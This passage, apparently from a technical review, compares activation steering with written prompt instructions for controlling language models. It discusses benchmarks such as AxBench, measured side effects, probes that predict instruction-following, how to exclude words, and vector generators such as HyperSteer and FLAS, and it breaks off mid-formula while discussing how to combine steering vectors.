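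|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase | 89.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 90% | 89% | 88.5% |
| One sentence | 71% | 94% | 29% | 93% | 13% | 86% |
| No commas | 31% | 95% | 33% | 91% | 63.5% | 92.5% |
| End with a question | 15.5% | 94% | 3.5% | 89% | 6% | 89% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 97.5% | 0% | 91.5% | 0% | 93.5% |

Written instructions beat every steering method on average in all three models. Averaged over the five constraints, they succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, while the best single steering method reached 39% in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 34% in Gemma. The exception is again lowercase, where the best vector in Gemma succeeded on one more question out of 200 than the written instruction did.

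The results for "one sentence" and "no commas" depend heavily on the model. Qwen was much easier to steer towards one sentence than Gemma, while Gemma was much easier to steer away from commas. A developer can't assume that steering for an instruction will work well in one model just because it works well in another of similar size.

Unsteered Qwen ended its answer with a question on 16% of the 200 test questions, and every steering method lowered that rate.

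### Why did the fixed ending fail?

The vector that Stolfo and colleagues extracted for closing phrases probably failed because it averaged over many different ones. That can't explain why the vector for "Hope this helps!" failed, because all 100 extraction prompts with the instruction contained those same words, so averaging should have preserved them.

One possible reason is timing. The model should write "Hope" only when the answer is otherwise complete, but a constant vector applies the same push throughout. A weak push may never produce the words, and a strong one may disrupt the answer long before the end. The vector also comes from a point before the answer begins, when the model may represent that a special ending is required but not its exact words, since it can copy them from the prompt later.

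Timing would also help explain why lowercase is the easiest constraint, since that constraint applies equally to every word. But timing is not the whole explanation, because avoiding commas also applies to the entire answer, and the best vectors for Qwen and Llama succeeded on only about a third of the questions. Cai and colleagues didn't test steering that starts late in the answer, which would directly separate the timing of the ending from its wording.

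### How well tuned was the steering?

Cai and colleagues tried only three layers in each model for the four main methods, and five strengths, from 0.5 to 2.5. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. The lowest strength was best in 26 of the 48 combinations of method, model and constraint for which they report a setting. For the lowercase constraint, the best setting was always the lowest strength at the latest of the three layers. A weaker vector or a later layer might therefore have worked better.

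They also picked the best steering setting for each constraint using the same 200 questions on which they report the results, which favoured steering because some of the winning settings were probably lucky. A success rate measured on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. Picking settings this way may have added a few points to the steering scores, but it can't explain gaps of 50 points or more in favour of written instructions. Better tuning might narrow some of those gaps, but the fixed ending would need a large improvement because every setting scored zero on it.

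Inference-time intervention (ITI), which changes the outputs of selected attention heads, had a more basic tuning problem. It trains a probe on each head to distinguish prompts with the instruction from prompts without it, then selects the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. In Qwen3-8B, between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads scored 100% for each constraint, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determined which 48 were used. ITI's average success rate was 3.2%, the same as with no steering. Probe accuracy was clearly a poor guide to which heads to change. Because the selection was arbitrary, ITI's low score is also weak evidence about how well steering through attention heads could work.

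The judge, Qwen3-8B, was also one of the models under test, so it might have been biased toward its own style of answer. But written instructions won by similar margins in Llama and Gemma, so any such bias probably didn't decide the comparison.

### Steering towards concepts

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on a much larger set of targets. Its 500 targets are concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features, covering ordinary text, code and mathematics. The steered model answers open-ended requests that have nothing to do with the concept. Another model then gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the request ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

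$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer that scores 2 for the concept and 2 for fluency but 0 for following the request gets 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33.

Prompting is a strong baseline on this benchmark. Xenos and colleagues found that asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than even their filtered vectors. Wu and colleagues state in their subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

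A constraint such as lowercase is compatible with almost any question, but the prompts in AxBench require the model to include the concept even if it seems out of place, so some loss of relevance is part of the task. The judge's scores are also a rough measure. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters.

### What does steering damage?

Steering can harm more than relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using concepts like those in AxBench, and measured eleven side effects. These were changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, obedience to IFEval's written instructions, how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones.

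To combine the measures, they converted each change into a share of the measure's full range and averaged the results:

$$\text{side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

Here $D_j$ is how much worse measure $j$ got than with the unsteered model, so a negative value is an improvement. A result of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It learns a vector for every layer and a gate that adjusts the steering strength at each token according to the activation there. A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, so the choice of metric can change which method looks better.

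The table shows why, with results for Gemma 2 2B on 50 text concepts with English requests. Each method is shown at the strength that gave it the best overall score. The three columns show changes from the unsteered model in scores that range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
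| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| HyperSteer, a network that generates vectors from descriptions | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The mean difference, the method behind instruction vectors, produced a third of the good prompt's effect and reduced relevance more than twice as much. A-PSR produced the strongest expression of the concept but also reduced relevance much more than the good prompt did. Its single-layer version was worse on every measure, which suggests that intervening at a single layer is often not enough. This fits Bigoulaeva and colleagues' finding that some patches work only when they cover two layers.

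Prompts also vary in quality, and steering would look better compared with carelessly written prompts than with good ones. The fixed prompt, which tells the model to include the concept "even if it is not related to the question", had about the same effect on the concept and on relevance as HyperSteer, but its output remained much more fluent.

Yang and colleagues checked whether their conclusion depends on giving all eleven side effects equal weight. They drew a million random sets of weights, and some other method beat the prompt on both the concept and the side effects in less than 0.2% of them for either model. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, this rose to 11% for the 2B model and 8% for the 9B model.

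This result is fairly robust, but it doesn't show that prompting is always better. A-PSR has a stronger effect than the prompt but also more side effects, so a developer who cares mainly about expressing the concept might reasonably choose it. A vector's strength is also easy to adjust, while Yang and colleagues tested each prompt at only one strength.

As in the benchmark by Cai and colleagues, the tuning was limited. All the single-layer methods used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. The researchers chose that layer because HyperSteer and two other methods had been trained on it, which may have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. They also used one strength per method for all concepts, whereas Stolfo and colleagues chose a layer for each instruction and computed the strength at each token. A carefully tuned mean difference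 would probably perform better than the table shows.

### Why stronger steering does more harm

Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect as Yang and colleagues increased the strength. When Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini away from particular words, stronger steering also improved compliance but gradually reduced quality.

A calculation by Cai and colleagues gives one reason to expect this. Let $\psi(x)$ be any smooth score that the rest of the model computes from an activation $x$, such as the score of a lowercase token. Adding $\lambda v$ changes it by

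$$\psi(x + \lambda v) - \psi(x) = \lambda\, \nabla\psi(x) \cdot v + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \lambda^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$$

The first term is the predicted effect, and the remainder $r$ is the error in that prediction. The upper bound on the error depends on $M$, which measures how quickly the slope of the score can change. Doubling the strength $\lambda$ doubles the first term but quadruples the bound on the error.

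The formula shows why a direction that works well at low strength may behave differently at high strength, though not that the error is harmful or ever reaches its limit. The strengths in the benchmark by Cai and colleagues were fairly large. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, even the lowest strength turns the activation by about 27 degrees, and the highest turns it by 68.

Steering also did damage in some of their other tests. When they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B reason more briefly about mathematics problems, a written instruction shortened its reasoning by 30% and lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 47.2%. The strongest steering shortened the reasoning by only 23% but lowered accuracy to 33.8%.

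Steering sometimes matched prompting at the first step of a task but did worse at the next. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that no suitable tool was available. It chose correctly 42% of the time with the best vector and 40.5% of the time with prompting. But after the user had supplied the missing information or tool, the steered model completed the call in only 16% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the prompted model. One possible reason is that the vector stayed on and kept pushing the model to ask or decline when it should have called the tool. A written instruction can state when it applies, and the model can check whether that condition still holds.

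### Adding a vector to a written instruction

A vector usually can't replace the written instruction, but it may still help when the instruction alone fails. When the prompt already contained the instruction, steering with the vector clearly raised compliance in two of the four models that Stolfo and colleagues tested. In the other two, the effect was too small or uncertain to count as an improvement.

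These results suggest that a model may fail to follow an instruction it has read because it represents the instruction too weakly. The steering formula suits that problem because it adds more of the vector the further an activation falls short of the target $z$. It also does this while the model is writing its answer, when the instruction's influence may have faded.

Strengthening the representation of the instruction clearly helped only two models, which suggests that most failures had causes other than a weak representation. For example, a later component may not respond to the instruction, or a competing tendency may outweigh it. The evidence is limited, though, because some models already complied so often that steering could add little. The target $z$ is also an average that includes prompts on which the model would have failed, so it may be too low to correct the failures.

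### A direction that predicts success

Heo and colleagues gave models prompts that all contained an instruction and compared the cases where the model complied with those where it didn't, rather than comparing prompts with and without an instruction.

They wrote 100 tasks, such as drafting a CV, and paired each with five types of instruction from IFEval: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a given number of times, leave placeholders, and end with a given sentence. Using the same tasks for every type made a probe less likely to detect the task's subject instead of the instruction. They tested Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini.

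The probe that predicted success on unseen tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.88 used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the answer. The AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.58 halfway through the answer, and 0.72 to 0.86 at the end. Heo and colleagues suggest that activations in the middle mainly concern the next word. At the end, the probe may only be detecting whether the answer contains what the instruction required.

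The researchers infer from the probe's high score at the start that a model may "know" before it begins whether it will follow an instruction. But the probe did little better than guessing on new types of instruction. To check whether five types were too few to learn from, they repeated the experiment with 25 types and 20 tasks for each, and the probe still failed on unseen types.

#### Success or type of instruction?

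The same pattern could arise if the probe were recognising the type of instruction instead of predicting success. Suppose a model follows one type 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, with equal numbers of prompts. A probe that ranks prompts based only on instruction type, with the easier type higher, reaches an AUROC of 0.81. It would do equally well on unseen tasks, because the instruction types are the same, but it would have no basis for predicting success on a new type.

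This matters if the researchers trained each probe on all instruction types together, as their description suggests. The types differed in difficulty for at least one model. Phi-3 Mini followed every instruction to use a keyword a given number of times, but only 71% of instructions overall. The probe also scored highest on this model. Reporting the AUROC separately for each type would show how much the probe detects beyond the instruction type.

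The direction may also reflect how the prompt is phrased. Heo and colleagues varied the familiarity of the task, the difficulty of the instruction and the phrasing of the prompt, and report that the direction was most closely related to phrasing. This could explain why rewording a prompt without changing its meaning sometimes makes a model comply. If so, a developer whose instruction fails could try rewording it before trying a vector.

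#### How much does steering along it help?

The table shows the share of instructions each model followed when Heo and colleagues moved its last-layer activations along the success direction or a random one.

| Model | Unsteered | Random direction | Success direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

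The improvement over the unsteered model was 2 to 6 percentage points. The improvement over steering in a random direction was larger, but only because random steering lowered performance. GPT-4's ratings of the answers stayed the same or rose slightly, so the gain did not make the answers worse. After steering, the models still ignored between a quarter and two fifths of the instructions.

The gain is hard to interpret because the vector is added at the last layer, where it can do little more than favour particular tokens. The same is true of the features that He and colleagues added there. If the direction marks a state in which the model correctly represents its task, steering in an earlier layer would be a better way to produce that state.

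### Two directions with different uses

An instruction vector and the success direction answer different questions about an activation. The difference is easiest to see from the groups they compare:

| | First group of prompts | Second group of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction vector for lowercase | Contain "answer in lowercase" | Same queries without it |
| Success direction | Contain an instruction that the model follows | Contain an instruction that the model ignores |

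Both groups in the second row contain instructions, so taking the difference between their averages would largely remove whatever the model represents just because an instruction is present. The two directions could even be perpendicular. In that case, moving an activation along the success direction would not add an instruction to write in lowercase, and adding the lowercase vector would not make the model more likely to follow an instruction about keywords.

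If one success direction worked for every instruction, a developer could leave all instructions in words and add a single vector to make the model follow them more often. The failure on unseen types suggests that no such direction exists in these models, or at least that a linear probe can't find it from 25 types. The developer would then need a separate success direction for each type, trained on examples of both success and failure. If the model always followed an instruction, as Phi-3 Mini does with keyword counts, there would be no failures to train on and no need for the vector.

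## What happens when the instruction contains a number or a word to fill in?

"Answer in lowercase" means the same thing every time, but "use at most n sentences" and "include the word w" are templates with a blank for the user to fill in. A developer could in principle store a vector for every word in a dictionary, but not for every sentence a user might want at the end of an answer.

The obvious shortcut is to average over the fillings as well as over the queries. Suppose that filling the blank with $w$ shifts the activation by $s + p(w)$, where $s$ is the part that all versions of the instruction share. Averaging over $K$ fillings gives

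$$v = s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(w_k)$$

If the $K$ variable parts are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the average keeps only $1/K$ of each. With 100 different closing sentences, the average contains 1% of the requested one and 1% of each of the other 99.

The vector that Stolfo and colleagues extracted for ending with a given sentence seems to have lost the sentence in this way. Their layer search found no usable layer for the vector without the written instruction, but with the instruction in the prompt, it found a layer where the vector helped in three of the four models. We would expect this if $s$ survived the averaging, because the vector could then signal that a special ending is due while the model copied the words from the prompt. The evidence is weak because the search used only 8 prompts per instruction.

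Numbers behave differently because they have an order. If $p(n)$ grows in proportion to $n$, averaging over the limits from one to five gives the vector for three. Some format instructions have the same problem, such as a prompt that asks for exactly six bullet points. A vector averaged over many counts may make the model write a list, but the list will have six points only by chance.

### Turning the number into a strength

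Stolfo and colleagues extracted a single vector for conciseness because a separate vector for every possible length seemed impractical. They extracted it using 50 base queries with and without phrases such as "The answer should be brief". They then added it at layer 12 of Phi-3 Mini, setting its strength by hand instead of computing it at each token. The table shows the model's answers to a request for a film plot involving dreams, fist fighting and superpowers.

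| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The word count falls at every step, but the sentence count rises slightly between strengths 5 and 10. The vector changes the plot as well as the length. The hero is an artist called Alex at strength 0, an artist called Leo at 5, and an unnamed girl at 40. Answers to 50 other queries also got shorter as the strength increased, and a vector for verbosity made them longer.

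The researchers then took 200 other base queries and added a written limit of one, two, three, four or five sentences. Steering towards conciseness at strength 20 significantly increased compliance with every limit. The vector and its strength were the same for all five limits, so the number came only from the prompt. The experiment shows that a general push towards brevity helps a model follow a written limit.

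"At most" is also a lenient test, because a one-sentence answer satisfies all five limits. A vector that cut every answer to one sentence would get a perfect score, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that steering controls the number. Steering didn't cut every answer to one sentence here, since answers with a limit of five sentences still varied in length.

An instruction like "exactly four sentences" is harder to satisfy by accident. Stolfo and colleagues extracted a separate vector for each number of sentences from one to five, and added it to prompts that contained the matching written instruction. Compliance rose significantly for four of the five numbers. This is better evidence that a vector can encode a number, though some of the gain could come from the vectors making the model more likely to follow length instructions in general. A stricter test would add the vector for four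 to a prompt that asks for two sentences, and check whether the model writes four or two.

There may be a shortcut to these vectors. The researchers drew a t-SNE map of the individual activation differences at layer 12, and the points ran roughly along a line from short answers to long ones. If the line is real, the vector for $n$ sentences is approximately

$$v(n) \approx a + n\,b$$

and a developer could estimate $a$ and $b$ from a few numbers and calculate the rest. However, t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours, and can distort the distances between them. The differences for three, four and five sentences also clustered at one end, so the model may represent "several" more clearly than it represents "four".

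### Why a strength is not a count

A strength of 20 is a distance in activation space, and its effect on length depends on how long the answer would otherwise have been. In the film example, it cut the answer from 324 words to 81, a quarter of the original length. If it cut every answer to a quarter, a 12-sentence answer would shrink to 3 sentences and a 40-sentence one to 10, so only the first would meet a limit of five. To choose the right strength for each query, the developer would need to know how long the unsteered answer would be.

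Obeying a limit also requires the model to keep track of how much it has written. When the limit is in the prompt, attention heads can attend to the word "five" at every step, and later components can compare it with the number of sentences so far. A constant vector is just as strong after the second sentence as after the fifth, so it can make long answers rarer but can't create a sharp cutoff at five.

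Software around the model could count the sentences and increase the strength as the limit approached. That might produce a more natural ending than cutting the answer off, but the software would be doing the counting. Adjusting the strength is much better suited to instructions that are a matter of degree, such as "be brief".

### Computing a vector for each word

Words have no natural order, so a developer can't get "volcano" by scaling up a vector for "fish". Stolfo and colleagues computed a new vector for each keyword. They added requests such as "please include the word w" to 20 base queries, which often had nothing to do with the word, and took the mean difference in activations as usual. This takes little compute, because the model only processes the prompts without generating answers. If the developer saves the activations for the 20 base queries, each new word takes 20 further runs.

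On 86 prompts from IFEval, each with one required keyword, steering made Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 2B include the keyword more often, whether or not the prompt also contained the instruction. It lowered the quality of Phi-3 Mini's responses by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The usual formula sometimes gave too weak a push, particularly in Gemma. One likely reason is that a word unrelated to the query needs a stronger push than one that would fit anyway. The researchers therefore tried several strengths, up to roughly twice what the formula suggested, and used a separate set of questions to choose one. Any single strength is a compromise, because the push that gets "goal" into an answer about football may be far too weak for an answer about volcanoes.

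Timing may be one reason why even a vector for a single fixed ending failed. It is much less of a problem for keywords, because a keyword can appear anywhere and only needs to appear once, so a constant push towards it has a chance to succeed at every step.

To get the vector, the developer still has to write the instruction and run the model on it 20 times. For a keyword that the developer needs only once, it would be easier to leave the instruction in the prompt. The vector is worth computing only if the developer will reuse it, wants to adjust its strength, or finds that the model ignores the written instruction.

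### Why did the vector for "do not use" promote the word?

Stolfo and colleagues first tried using the same method to exclude words, with instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer". When they projected the resulting vectors onto Phi-3 Mini's vocabulary, many promoted the forbidden word. The vector for excluding "fish" promoted "fish", "Fish" and "marine", and the one for excluding "books" promoted "books" and "book". They took these vectors from layer 30 of 32, and the projection is more reliable this close to the output than in the middle of the model.

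There were exceptions. The vector against "adult" promoted "youth" and "children", and the one against "hypothesis" promoted "instead" and its Italian equivalent, "invece". In those cases the model may have represented possible substitutes, or the idea of substitution.

The researchers then computed the vector for including the word and subtracted it. On validation prompts, this was more accurate than adding the exclusion vector and better balanced accuracy against repetitive output. On 117 test prompts, it made forbidden words less frequent, with or without the written instruction. One prompt asked for a guide to some business software without the word "step". The unsteered model ended its guide with "By following these steps", while the steered one wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

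A simple decomposition would explain why subtraction works better. Let $w$ now stand for the part of the vector that represents the word, $i$ for the demand to include it and $e$ for the demand to exclude it:

$$v_{\text{include}} = w + i, \qquad v_{\text{exclude}} = w + e$$

Adding $v_{\text{exclude}}$ adds $w$, which makes the word more likely unless $e$ is strong enough to counteract it. Subtracting $v_{\text{include}}$ removes $w$. The results suggest that $w$ is a large part of both vectors and that $e$ doesn't work well when added as a constant vector.

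We could test whether exclusion has its own direction by computing $v_{\text{exclude}} - v_{\text{include}} = e - i$, in which the word cancels out. Adding this difference to a prompt that says "include the word fish" should make the model avoid "fish". If this worked for words not used in the extraction, a library could store "avoid" as one entry and leave the word in the prompt.

#### Naming a word and then suppressing it

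Later work on written bans suggests why $e$ might be weak. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an expected one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The outcome depended on $P_0$, the probability of the word without the ban. Across 40,000 sampled answers, the chance of a violation was approximately

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76\,P_0}}$$

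This gives 5% when the word was very unlikely to begin with and 45% when it was almost certain. Individual prompts varied a lot around the curve.

With the ban in the prompt, the forbidden word still became more probable in the late layers. In successful cases with a high $P_0$, its probability peaked around layer 25 of 28 and then fell, while in the failures it kept rising. When Rana overwrote activations in layers 20 to 27 with those from a run without the ban, the word became more likely in the successful cases. The same change in early layers had no effect. So the model seems to raise the word's probability first and suppress it near the end.

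If Phi-3 Mini works similarly, a vector extracted before the suppression is complete would contain the word without much of the suppression. Some of the suppression may also come from attention heads that attend to the ban in the prompt, and that ban is absent when a developer steers without the written instruction. In Qwen, attention in the last layer pushed against the forbidden word more strongly in successes than in failures, though these effects were small compared with the feed-forward network's push towards it.

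Telling a model not to say a word sometimes makes the word more likely, but most failures seem to happen because the ban suppresses the word too weakly. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't distinguish them.

#### Can a vector represent what a negation applies to?

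A negation has to apply to something, and that relation may be hard to fit into a single vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted function vectors for two tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. One task was to find the negating word, such as "not", in a sentence. The other was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. They tested the vectors, without examples in the prompt, on sentences the models had handled correctly when given ten examples.

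The function vectors found the negating word with about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. Their accuracy in finding the scope of the negation ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector and the form of the answer. This may be partly because most of the scope tasks required an answer of several words. The results are only indirect evidence about bans, because recognising a negation in a sentence is different from obeying one, but they fit the idea that a vector can encode the presence of a negation more easily than it can encode what is negated.

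### Steering away from a word or blocking it

Subtracting a word's direction has also worked less well than a written instruction not to use the word. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B play Taboo in Italian. The player must describe a target word without using five forbidden words, which are usually the most natural choices. They used 194 cards from the board game and also counted related forms of the forbidden words as violations.

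They ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is w" and found the sparse-autoencoder feature that responded most strongly to each word. They then averaged these features' directions across all the words on a card and steered the model away from the average. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

| Method | Descriptions that obeyed the rules |
|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% |
| Steering away from the features | 55.7% |
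| Written ban | 91.2% |
| Blocking words as the model writes them | 96.4% |
| Blocking the tokens in advance | 98.5% |

Steering helped, but averaging the five directions probably weakened it. If they are perpendicular, each contributes only a fifth of its full strength. The method also relies on a single feature to capture a word, but He and colleagues needed about 15 features for their instructions.

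The two blocking methods stop the software from picking tokens that would produce a forbidden word, and they don't use representations at all. A ban on a word's stem may also block words that should be allowed, but a developer who only needs to keep certain words out of an answer has little reason to use a vector.

Candussio and colleagues argue that steering has a compensating advantage, because the target was easier to guess from the steered descriptions. With Gemma as the guesser, the target's first token was among the ten most likely for 21.1% of steered descriptions and 11.3% of those written under the ban. They suggest this is because steering leaves the underlying associations intact. A simpler explanation is that 44% of the steered descriptions broke the rules, mostly by using the words that make the target easy to guess. Comparing only the descriptions that obeyed the rules would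 help settle this.

### Generating a vector from a description

Computing a vector on demand still requires collecting activations for each new word. A network trained to translate text into vectors could skip that step, and in principle it could handle a number, a keyword or a whole sentence the same way. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one such network for Gemma 2 2B and another for Gemma 2 9B. They call each one a hypernetwork, the general term for a network whose output sets part of another network's computation.

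HyperSteer starts as a copy of the model it will steer, without some of the later layers. It reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a small network at the end turns the copy's activation at the last token into a vector. The researchers add this vector at layer 20 of the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and train HyperSteer so that the vector makes the original model more likely to produce an example answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the more than one million training examples, which cover about 16,000 descriptions with 72 queries each.

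One version reads only the description, a second reads the description followed by the query, and a third reads the description and uses attention to look up the steered model's activations on the query. The table gives their AxBench scores, on a scale from 0 to 2. "Seen" means the description was in the training data, though the test queries were new.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
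|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and query | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |

HyperSteer matched prompting only on descriptions it saw in training, though the study's abstract describes it as "on par with steering-via-prompting" without that qualification. On unseen descriptions, which matter most for a template that can be filled in endless ways, prompting scored about 0.15 higher in both models. HyperSteer still scored much higher on these than the mean difference, which had examples of the concept it was steering towards. HyperSteer's score on unseen descriptions rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training descriptions was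 multiplied by the same factor, so closing the gap with prompting this way could take a lot more data.

The difference between HyperSteer's versions may matter more for a library than the comparison with prompting. A vector generated from the description alone is the same for every query, so a developer could store it. Also giving HyperSteer the activations raised the score for unseen descriptions in the 2B model from 0.373 to 0.608, but the resulting vector is specific to one query. This suggests that much of a good intervention depends on the query, and a fixed library entry can't include that part.

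### A push that changes along the way

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, go further and don't produce a fixed vector at all. Their method, FLAS, trains a network $v_\theta$ that reads a description $c$ and the current activation $h$, and computes which way to move. It moves the activation a small step, then computes the next step from the new activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \frac{T}{N}\, v_\theta(h, t, c)$$

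Here $N$ is the number of steps, normally 3, and $T$ sets the overall strength. The network's input $t$ starts at 0 and grows by $T/N$ with each step, marking how far along the process is. If $v_\theta$ always gave the same direction $\delta(c)$, the steps would add up to $T\,\delta(c)$, and FLAS would reduce to adding an ordinary steering vector. In practice, the early steps pointed in quite different directions from the later ones, and the total change varied from token to token. The average cosine similarity between the changes at two positions was 0.29, whereas a constant vector would give 1.

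For unseen descriptions, FLAS scored 1.015 in Gemma 2 2B and 1.113 in the 9B model. Jin and colleagues describe it as the first learned steering method to consistently outperform prompting on AxBench. With a single step it scored 0.837 in the 2B model, so the repeated steps account for a good part of its lead. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training descriptions to overtake prompting.

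The claim is reasonable for the 2B model but weak for the 9B one, where the lead over prompting was only 0.022. The 95% confidence interval for FLAS in the 2B model extends about 0.046 either way, and a similar uncertainty in the 9B model would exceed that lead. The comparison is also inexact because the prompting scores come from earlier studies, and Jin and colleagues drew their own sample of 100 unseen concepts, since the AxBench team never released its list. Both FLAS and HyperSteer were trained on answers by GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, so they may have learned a style that it scores highly.

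In independent tests by Yang and colleagues, FLAS expressed the concept slightly more strongly than a good prompt in Gemma 2 2B, with a gain of 1.06 compared with 0.96. But it reduced the relevance of the answers by 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, FLAS's gain fell to 0.47, while the prompt's rose slightly. They trained FLAS on the same 500 concepts they used for testing, and the full version, trained on 16,000, might perform better.

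None of these tests shows whether a generator can handle a new number or word in a familiar instruction. The AxBench descriptions are labels such as "references to legal terminology", so an unseen description is a new topic rather than a new value in a familiar template. The judge also scores how clearly an answer expresses a concept, which is a poor way to check a limit of seven sentences. A suitable test would train the generator on limits of two, four, six and eight sentences, ask it for five and seven, and have a program count the sentences in the output. It could do the same for keywords and closing sentences.

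### Is a generator still a library?

An ordinary library contains finished entries that someone can inspect, test and reuse. The version of HyperSteer that reads only the description could fill such a library, because its vectors don't depend on the query. A developer could generate a vector for each common instruction and keep those that pass a test. But this is the weakest version of HyperSteer. The more successful generators compute something new for every query, so the developer can test the generator but can't approve its individual outputs in advance.

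The developer still has to write the instruction in words, such as "include the word fish", but sends it to the generator, a second network, instead of putting it in the prompt. For Gemma 2 2B, the best version of HyperSteer has about as many weights as the model it steers. FLAS is much smaller, at 98 million trained weights, though it also reuses some of the model's own layers to process the description. With both methods, the developer has to train a separate generator for each model.

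This arrangement could be worthwhile if it gave better control than the prompt, for example by letting developers adjust an instruction's strength or keep it in force through a long conversation. Developers would still have to write instructions, and they would maintain the generator instead of a collection of vectors. For templates, it may be more practical to keep the number or word in the prompt and store only the fixed part, as with the conciseness vector and the written sentence limits.

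## Can several instruction representations be combined?

A request for a short answer in German without commas would need three library entries at once. A library of 25 instructions, the number of types in IFEval, allows 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. If developers can add entries together, 25 vectors cover all of these combinations, and developers might even assemble entries for new tasks from old ones. The library is much less useful if every combination needs its own tuning.

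### Two vectors at one layer

The simplest way to combine two instruction vectors is to add both to the same activation, but this goes wrong if the vectors overlap. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be unit instruction vectors with cosine similarity 0.6. Suppose each instruction takes effect when the activation's projection onto its vector increases by 5.

Adding $5u_1$ moves the activation 5 further along $u_1$, but also $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ further along $u_2$. Adding $5u_2$ does the reverse. With both, the activation extends 8 further along each vector, so both instructions are 60% too strong. To correct this, we add $a$ of the first vector and $b$ of the second, and solve

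$$a + 0.6\,b = 5, \qquad 0.6\,a + b = 5$$

The solution is $a = b = 3.125$. The same method works for any number of vectors, as long as none of them is a combination of the others.

Vectors that partly oppose each other have the opposite problem, because adding one reduces the projection onto the other. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. If we added 5 of each, both projections would rise by only 2.75. Solving the equations for a rise of 5 gives 9.1 of each, which makes the combined vector 9.5 long, compared with 5.6 when the cosine is 0.6. Longer vectors tend to do more damage, so opposing instructions are harder to combine safely even when the equations have a solution.

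The steering formula that Stolfo and colleagues use adds only what is missing, so applying it to one vector after the other makes part of this correction automatically. After the first step adds $5u_1$, the projection on $u_2$ has already risen by 3, so the second step adds only $2u_2$. That raises the projection on $u_1$ by a further 1.2, to 6.2 instead of 5. Repeating the two steps would converge on 3.125 of each vector.

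Solving the equations fixes the geometry at one layer, but it can't control what later layers do with the result. Suppose the two vectors are perpendicular, so that they need no correction, and each raises its own projection, $p_1$ or $p_2$, from 0 to 5. A neuron in a later layer computes

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 6)$$

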